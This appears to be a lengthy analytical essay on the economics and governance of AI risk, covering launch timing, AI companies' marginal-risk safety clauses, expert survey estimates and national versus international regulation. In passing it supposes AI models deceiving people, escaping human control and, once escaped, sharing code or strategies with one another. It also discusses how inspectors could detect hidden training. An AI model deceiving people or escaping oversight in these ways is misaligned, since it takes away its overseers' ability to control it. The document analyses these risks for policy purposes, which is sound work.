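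The opposite follows if people need only about 70 good years, because the young could still lose years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people undervalue extra years mainly when they picture being ill during them. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

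A footnote in the paper raises a harder problem about distribution by letting the launch risk stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as bad as the certain death of 20% of people. Most people would probably refuse to kill a fifth of humanity to give the rest very long lives. Bostrom has replied that the simplest model ignores distribution, that killing a fifth of people by lottery would make lives extremely unequal, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed.

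Favouring a three-year delay today need not lead people to postpone the launch for ever, even if the average person always has 40 years left. As long as safety research keeps working, the launch risk will be closer to the threshold after a year, so a new calculation will give a delay of two years rather than another three.

People could still keep postponing superintelligence for other reasons. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, and adds that the people deciding may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He expects competition to prevent endless delay unless one company, country or international body controls the technology.

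Real pauses could also go wrong in ways that a launch date doesn't capture. Bostrom lists many, including development moving to less careful countries and hardware improving so much during the pause that AI later advances abruptly. In either case, the launch risk might rise during the pause, and Binder's rule would no longer apply. Bostrom worries less about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. At present, such a lead would last only a few months.

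### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more favourable view of speed by looking at technology as a whole. Suppose the annual hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level and v(A) the speed at which technology passes through it, then

cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each stage and so halves the cumulative hazard. If a dangerous stage has a hazard of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance is 4.9%. If progress stopped during that stage, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

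The gain may still be small compared with the risk from superintelligence. In one of their simulations, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and civilisation has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the example with Binder's rule, just the first year of waiting cuts the launch risk by about two percentage points. Shorter exposure to other dangers is therefore a weak reason to hurry the launch unless safety research makes very little progress.

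The result also changes if speed itself affects the hazard. For the same dangerous stage, the outcomes are:

| Speed of progress | Annual hazard | Length of the stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2% | 50 years | 9.5% |
| Doubled, hazard unchanged | 0.2% | 25 years | 4.9% |
| Doubled, hazard doubles | 0.4% | 25 years | 9.5% |
| Doubled, hazard quadruples | 0.8% | 25 years | 18.1% |

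If doubling the speed of technological development doubles the hazard, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last one. Slowing down then doesn't reduce the total risk, though stopping altogether would avoid the risks still to come. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may be high. That rate has an upper limit if doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard.

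Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* treats the risk from AI similarly. According to Bostrom's summary, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which is measured by η. *The Economics of p(doom)*, where faster growth can itself raise the extinction hazard, finds that society should accept very little extinction risk if η is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow, but much more if η is 1 or less. Jones finds that the acceptable risk also rises greatly if AI lowers mortality, the benefit that accounts for most of Bostrom's 97%.

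Policy can strengthen Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed, because richer societies give up more for safety. The hazard may then rise at first and later fall. In their main model, η must be above 1 for the hazard to fall fast enough that civilisation could last indefinitely.

A government that responds too slowly can reverse the result. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor for how weak safety measures are. That factor shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero, because safety measures improve too slowly to offset the growth in technology.

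Binder makes a similar assumption, since the launch risk in Binder's rule falls as time passes, regardless of progress in AI. In proposing a late pause, Bostrom assumes that much of the most useful safety work has to wait for advanced systems. If he is right, slowing development also delays that work, and the years gained before those systems exist are worth less than a constant k implies.

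## AI companies' risk relative to their competitors

An AI company that delays a model or adds costly safeguards can't be sure its rivals will do the same. If they don't, much of the danger may remain. Several companies have therefore adopted rules for judging their own models by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already create. Under these rules, a company treats its rivals' risk as part of the background and may relax its safeguards if it thinks doing so would add little risk.

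### The clauses

These rules appear in companies' safety frameworks, the published documents that set out how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will then use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with a similarly dangerous capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

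1. judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
2. announce publicly that it is making the change;
3. keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

In OpenAI's ordinary release decisions, an internal advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The provision for this doesn't require a public announcement.

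OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes tougher safeguards during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of new monitoring at about 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The announced changes tighten safeguards but leave open whether the new framework will keep the marginal risk clause.

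OpenAI is not alone. In a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors:

| Company | How rivals' models could matter in October 2025 |
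|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacked comparable ones |
| Anthropic | It might lower safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | It rated a model "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
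| Microsoft | It compared a model's dangerous capabilities with existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It counted only help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

### Four developers

Whether a company can safely ignore its rivals' risk depends on how the risks combine. Suppose four developers each have a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, for instance by escaping human control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one developer makes its model completely safe, the chance falls to 14.3%, so each developer adds about 4.3 percentage points. A lone developer would add 5 points, so each of the four has nearly as much reason to be careful as it would without competitors.

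Now suppose the danger comes from a terrorist who needs help from one unsafe model, and any of the four would do. The chance of a successful attack is 5% as long as at least one unsafe model is available.

| Developers with full safeguards | Risk if each model can cause a catastrophe by itself | Risk if a terrorist needs any one unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 5% |
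| 3 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The terrorism risk is inelastic for each developer acting alone, but the four could reduce it together. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the risk, even though the four models together create the entire 5%. Read literally, Meta's test would not count any of the models as critical, because the attack would still happen if any one of them were missing.

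Williams and colleagues compare this to someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would still hold every mine liable.

A developer's best choice in the terrorism example depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose that safeguards cost each developer $1 billion and that removing the 5% risk is worth $2 billion to each. A developer that adds safeguards comes out $1 billion ahead if the other three have them, and loses $1 billion if any of them doesn't. The situation is therefore stable if all four developers have safeguards or if none do, because no developer gains by changing course alone. A developer that is unsure about the others should pay for safeguards only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all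 three have them. Even if each is independently 70% likely to have them, the chance that all three do is only 34%.

### Anthropic's third version

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". But a clause quoted by Williams and colleagues let Anthropic lower those safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

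Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more advanced models need. It cited a RAND report which found that nobody can yet secure a model against top-priority attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this collective action problem had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

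The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
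| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the threat | Meet a higher standard, probably including security against well-resourced thieves |
| Replace or dramatically speed up top research teams | Research stronger security, monitor its own AI development closely, and publish the results | Show that neither states, insiders nor the AI itself is likely to cause a catastrophe |

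Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* connects the two lists. It has no clause for lowering safeguards. Instead, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors, and version 3.4, of July 2026, keeps all of them:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
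- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The two promises to delay fit the terrorism example well, because they apply when Anthropic's model is the only one available or when all its rivals are safe, and in both situations Anthropic's safeguards would remove the whole 5% risk. They fit less well when risks are independent, as when models can cause a catastrophe by themselves. One developer's safeguards would then reduce the risk by more than 4 percentage points even if its three rivals had none, yet neither promise would apply. Anthropic says only that it would strongly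 consider a pause in such cases.

Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, also still include a marginal risk argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and uses this argument to proceed, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits, and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

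In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund identify the policy's starting point as a major change. Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to similar decisions if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. When it doesn't know, the new rule leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one did.

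Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause. They came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in use. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought that keeping the old clause would have tempted the company to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

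According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including aggressively filtering biological questions and delaying its Mythos model. Those choices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't bind the company when a future delay would require a much larger sacrifice.

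### What a company would have to verify

Before a company relaxes safeguards because of a rival, it has to establish three things, Williams and colleagues argue:

1. The rival's model really has the dangerous capability. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.
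2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques can be equally effective. Outsiders who test a model may not detect everything its developer has done.
3. Relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The company has to decide how large a meaningful increase is and which safeguards it can weaken without causing one.

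A company that is 90% sure of each of the three points has a 27% chance of being wrong about at least one, if its errors are independent. They may not be, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's safeguards.

For misuse, the third point holds only under two conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt. The first is that attackers know about the rival's unsafe model and can easily switch to it. If only 70% of would-be terrorists could find and run the unsafe model already available, the risk would be 3.5%, and a better-known developer that dropped its safeguards would raise it to 5%. The second condition is that attackers gain nothing from combining two models, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths.

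The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. If a chatbot with weak safeguards gives fatal medical advice to one user in a million, a rival with 10 million users causes 10 deaths. A company with 90 million users that relaxes its safeguards to match causes another 90. For loss of control, the total risk could rise even faster than it would if each company's risk were independent, since escaped models might exchange code or strategies.

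A rival's risk is also more fixed in some cases than in others. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can still strengthen its safeguards. The EU's code of practice for AI developers seems to reflect part of this distinction. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but is less clear about other safeguards.

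OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three developers block 99% of dangerous requests and a fourth blocks 60%. The three could drop to 61% and still keep such a promise. If terrorists were already using the fourth model, the immediate risk might barely change. But if the fourth developer later improved to 99%, terrorists could switch to the other three. OpenAI's clause doesn't explicitly require restoring safeguards when a rival improves, so one company's temporary lapse could leave safeguards weaker across the industry long after that company had fixed its own.

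### Before AI or after it

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Companies can compare a new model with a world without AI, with the models of some past year, with their own previous model or with a competitor's. In the terrorism example, each model adds 5 points of risk compared with a world without AI, and none compared with a world that already has the other three models. Neither figure can be each model's share of the total added risk, because the four shares would add up to 20 points or to zero, and the true total is 5.

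Unlike a pre-AI baseline, a post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose the annual risk of some catastrophe was 1% before AI, each new model adds 0.2 percentage points, and companies have agreed not to let a release take the risk more than 0.5 points above the baseline.

| Release | Total annual risk | Above the previous release | Above the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
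| 3rd | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10th | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 20th | 5.0% | 0.2 points | 4.0 points |

The third release exceeds the limit when measured against the pre-AI baseline, but no release exceeds it when measured against the moving baseline, even though the risk has grown fivefold by the twentieth release. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also warned of it, calling it "risk creep".

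With a fixed baseline, though, a careful company would break the limit even with a model that adds no risk if rivals had already pushed the risk 2 points above the pre-AI level. Industry made a similar complaint about background ozone in *Murray Energy*. The court kept the health standard and allowed for background ozone in enforcement. An AI company could likewise report the total risk against a fixed baseline and discuss separately how much of it the company can change. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this, since Anthropic's policy requires them to assess absolute risk even when the company adds little to it.

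Transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. This principle is called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). Under it, a railway can't justify worse brakes by pointing to a rival with more crashes. The requirement becomes stricter as the best systems improve, whereas the AI clauses let a company move towards the least careful comparable rival.

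However, the transport principle alone would not limit the total risk from AI, because a new AI model usually operates alongside its competitors, whereas a new train often replaces an old one. In the first four-developer example, every model would pass because it is as safe as the others, but the total risk would still reach 18.5%.

### The case for marginal risk

Williams and colleagues object to using competitors' models as a baseline, but consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Nobody can reliably estimate the absolute probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, but a company can more easily test whether its model helps a novice more than a search engine does.

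A company that ignores its rivals altogether can also waste money. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, filters on the company's own model may block legitimate biologists and stop very few terrorists. The company might do more good by spending the money on a risk it can reduce. Biosecurity experts sometimes reason this way about a virus that many laboratories already hold, although those laboratories are strictly regulated.

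Anthropic argues for staying in the race on the stronger ground that a careful developer lowers its rivals' risk by doing research and influencing policy. The four-developer example shows roughly how much it would have to lower that risk. Suppose three rivals each carry an independent 5% risk and the careful developer carries 1%. The total risk is 15.1% if the careful developer takes part and 14.3% if it withdraws. To offset its own risk, it would have to lower each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.7%. That seems achievable, but no one has measured the effect, and a strong competitor may also make its rivals hurry.

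This argument is hard to reconcile with treating rivals' risks as unavoidable. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If companies copy one another's safeguards, they may also follow when one of them weakens its own. Suppose that strong safeguards reduce each developer's independent risk from 5% to 1%, and that three of the four developers have them. The combined risk is then 7.8%. If one of the three relaxes its safeguards, the combined risk rises to 11.5%, and if the other two follow, it reaches 18.5%. A company that assumed its rivals' behaviour was fixed would count only the first 3.7 percentage points of that increase and miss the other 7.

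Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so it is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic's own reasoning calls for it to push harder for rules that bind every developer than it had by March 2026. Amodei's November essay proposes principles for such legislation.

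## Comparing AI governance regimes by the risk each can change

Amodei's essay calls for laws that would bind every developer. Such laws could reduce risks that no company can reduce alone, but the size of the reduction depends on the kind of law. A *governance regime* is a set of rules, institutions and enforcement powers that govern how people develop and use AI. Licensing by one country and a treaty among many countries are different regimes, and each leaves a different part of the same risk unchanged.

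### What 272 experts expected mitigation to achieve

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do between late 2025 and late 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

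For each risk in each of two scenarios, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

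| Risk | Five-year chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with weapons | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9.0 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7.0 | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

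The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none fell below 5%.

Taken at face value, the table's estimates imply that all organisations and governments acting together could change between two-fifths and three-fifths of each risk over five years. The share is largest for competitive dynamics, which may be because racing is hard for one company or country to stop but much easier for all of them to stop at once.

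The figures are of little use for judging any particular law. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would sway the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing agency. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk was.

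Larger risks can also fall by more percentage points. If mitigation cut every risk by 40%, a 20% risk would fall by 8 points and a 10% risk by only 4, though neither would be easier to reduce. Comparing proportional reductions removes this effect. Power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by a smaller proportion, so starting size can't explain the difference between them. But the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 25% for power centralization under business as usual.

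Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. If the experts overstated the risk in both scenarios by the same factor, the number of percentage points removed would be too high, but the share of risk removed would still be right.

The percentages also shouldn't be added together, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone design a pathogen, for example, could belong to both of the top two categories. The percentages can't replace the extinction risks in Jones's model, because they include catastrophes short of extinction, such as a loss of $100 billion.

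### A comparison in six steps

To compare regimes, an analyst has to replace "mitigations" with named policies and estimate what each would change:

1. Fix the period and the actor, such as the next ten years and one national government.
2. List the parts of the risk by source. A government can license a developer, but it can't license "competitive dynamics".
3. Estimate each part under each regime, and with no new regime.
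4. Add *leakage*, which is risk that a rule moves elsewhere instead of removing, and interactions, where one measure changes what another achieves.
5. Weight the result by the chance that the regime holds, and include what happens if it fails.
6. Compare the value of the reduction with the cost.

Suppose a country faces an 8% risk of catastrophe from AI over ten years. Domestic developers account for 4 percentage points, foreign developers for 3, and models that people have already downloaded for 1. National licensing would halve the domestic risk. A treaty would halve both the domestic and the foreign risk if it held, but it has an even chance of failing and achieving nothing.

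| Source of risk | No new regime | National licensing | Treaty, if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic developers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Foreign developers | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Models already released | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Points removed | – | 2 | 3.5 |
| Points removed in expectation | – | 2 | 1.75 |

Licensing comes out slightly ahead. The treaty would need a better than 57% chance of holding to beat it. The released models add 1 point under every regime, so they don't affect the ranking. (Adding the parts is a small simplification. If the three sources are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.8%.)

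These numbers are invented, but halving a risk is close to what the Delphi experts expected from cost-effective effort. The harshest assumption is that a failed treaty achieves nothing. If the government could fall back on licensing, trying for the treaty would reduce risk by an expected 2.75 points, more than licensing alone, as long as the negotiations didn't delay the licensing law.

Defences, by contrast, can lower the risk from every source. If better network security and screening of DNA orders cut the risk from each source by a tenth, they would remove 0.8 of the 8 points, including some of the risk from models that nobody can recall. They would not need any foreign government's consent. If licensing had already cut the total to 6 points, the same defences would remove only 0.6.

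### When the risk moves abroad

Licensing may drive some development out of the country. A laboratory might relocate, or foreign rivals might win customers it can no longer serve. If that adds 1 point to foreign risk, licensing reduces total risk by 1 point instead of 2. The treaty is then the better choice because its expected reduction is 1.75 points, even with a 50% chance of failing.

An analyst who treats foreign risk as fixed at 3 points misses both the leakage from licensing and the treaty's main advantage. The analyst would give 2 points to both licensing and a treaty that holds, because only the cut in domestic risk would count. If the treaty has an even chance of holding, its score falls to 1 point.

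Adding costs makes the error clearer. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $100 billion. Licensing costs $80 billion over the ten years. The treaty costs $200 billion if it holds and nothing if it fails, so its expected cost is $100 billion.

| Assumption about foreign risk | Licensing removes | Net benefit | Treaty removes, in expectation | Net benefit |
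|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the treaty changes it | 2 points | $120bn | 1.75 points | $75bn |
| The treaty lowers it and licensing raises it | 1 point | $20bn | 1.75 points | $75bn |
| Nothing changes it | 2 points | $120bn | 1 point | $0 |

If the middle row is correct, an analyst who uses the bottom row picks the wrong regime and overstates its benefit sixfold.

Leakage can even make a rule harmful. Let D be the points that licensing removes at home, λ the share of that risk that would move abroad if development were equally dangerous there, and ρ how dangerous the relocated work actually is compared with the same work at home. The net reduction is

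D × (1 − λρ).

In the example, D is 2, λ is 0.5 and ρ is 1, so licensing removes 1 point. If foreign developers were twice as careless, ρ would be 2 and licensing would remove nothing. If they were three times as careless, ρ would be 3 and licensing would add 1 point.

Nobody has measured λ or ρ for AI, but there are rough estimates of how fast foreign rivals would catch up. The most detailed proposal for an international halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere,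 the next developer would probably take a couple of years.

In the earlier example of Binder's rule, where research cuts a 20% launch risk by 10% a year, six months of extra research would lower the risk by about 1 percentage point and two years by nearly 4. A national pause may still be useful as a stopgap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes one that would, for instance, require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers until the government had better measures ready.

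Supporters of a halt think leakage can be avoided. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. The United States has no comparable control over the foreign emissions that drift into Phoenix. If the team is right, countries inside the treaty can reduce much of the risk from countries outside it.

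### What governments can control

Steven Koonin, a Hoover Institution fellow and former US energy official, doubts that any government or coalition has that much control. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI at home. Controlling the development of more capable AI around the world is much harder, for three reasons:

- Inspectors would have little to find. Enriching uranium takes large plants that satellites can spot, and even a biological weapons programme leaves some traces. AI training looks like ordinary computing, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.
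- Countries tend to keep agreements that cost them little and break the rest. Koonin cites decades of disappointing climate agreements, and expects worse for AI because it also brings military power.
- Restraint means giving up better medicine, higher crop yields and economic growth, so doctors, farmers and many others would press governments to abandon it.

Koonin concludes that attempting comprehensive control would waste resources, burden the developers who comply and create an illusion of safety. The paper instead recommends confidential reporting by American laboratories, stronger defences, keeping the United States at the frontier, and narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons. In terms of the example, Koonin treats most of the 3 points of foreign risk as fixed and worries that strict domestic rules would increase that risk.

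Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about two years to reach the banned level. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. If a country refused to stop, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project directly.

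The two sides disagree most sharply about inspection, partly because they have different projects in mind. Koonin's example of undetectable training is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, concede that training a small model on one computer may be undetectable, but say that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Making those chips depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

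Koonin therefore seems too pessimistic in denying that AI has any physical chokepoints. The Berkeley professors would use the chokepoint to replace ordinary AI chips with ones that can run approved models but can't practically train new ones. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says that even stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple. The engineering may be simple, but inspectors would still have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would look for them using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, but admit that it is hard to predict how well such measures would work.

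Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. One approach is to let companies run existing models while technical checks prevent hidden training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists requirements for these checks, such as accounting for more than 95% of a system's computation or wiping its memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these requirements.

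AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes instead that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading AI companies, with access to the buildings, internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, but both governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable companies. Inspectors in known laboratories wouldn't find a secret one, so the plan would still need a way to track chips.

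Koonin's other two limits are harder to answer. A halt would avoid some of the loss by leaving current AI models available, but Scher and colleagues accept that it would forfeit future benefits and the United States' lead, and expose sensitive information to inspectors. They consider this worthwhile because they find even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. This absolute limit on tolerable risk explains why they want a halt, but it doesn't show how much risk a halt would remove, which depends on whether enough countries would comply.

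Neither Washington nor Beijing seems close to accepting one. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the American account of their September 2026 summit announced a dialogue on superintelligence and an incident-reporting channel, without enforcement or verification. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports a later understanding that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentioned it. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

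Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope at the moment of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of an article for *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an international standards body for AI as a realistic first step.

A 50% chance of holding is therefore a generous estimate for a treaty that countries tried to sign this year. When leakage is included, the example treaty removes more risk than licensing if its chance of holding is above 29%, and even that looks high today.

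### Short-run and long-run elasticity

A treaty that has little chance this year may have a better chance later. Economists distinguish short-run from long-run elasticity because people need time to respond to a change. When petrol prices rise, drivers can't do much this week, but over ten years they can buy smaller cars or move closer to work. Similarly, a government may be unable to change foreign AI risk within a year but able to within ten. Political will can also shift. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about international restraint, but notes that support for it might grow dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

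Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on preparing to regulate well. Their proposals include confidential reports from AI companies, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security against theft, and the recruitment of technical experts. Building these institutions takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger may start too late.

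The example can show the value of preparation, such as reporting rules and new staff. Suppose the 4 points of domestic risk are spread evenly over ten years and the danger becomes undeniable after four. A prepared government introduces licensing one year later, which halves the risk for the remaining five years and removes 1 point. An unprepared government takes four years to introduce licensing, so it halves the risk for only two years and removes 0.4 points. Preparation therefore removes an extra 0.6 points if the government acts, or 0.3 points on average if there is an even chance that it will. An analyst who counts only the effect of reporting rules and new staff on this year's risk would put their value at roughly zero.

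Winter and Bullock argue that early rules can be worse than none. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for a leading model. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to lower the limit.

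Their case for spending is weaker. They say governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the money many times over. But that depends on how much the measure helps if it works. If removing each point of risk is worth $100 billion, a 5% chance of removing 0.6 points is worth $3 billion, which would pay for a large government agency but is far from unlimited.

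Waiting can also make a risk less elastic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today, and the trend continues, the number falls quickly:

| Years from now | Chips needed for the same model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 |
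| 6 | 140 |
| 8 | 15 |

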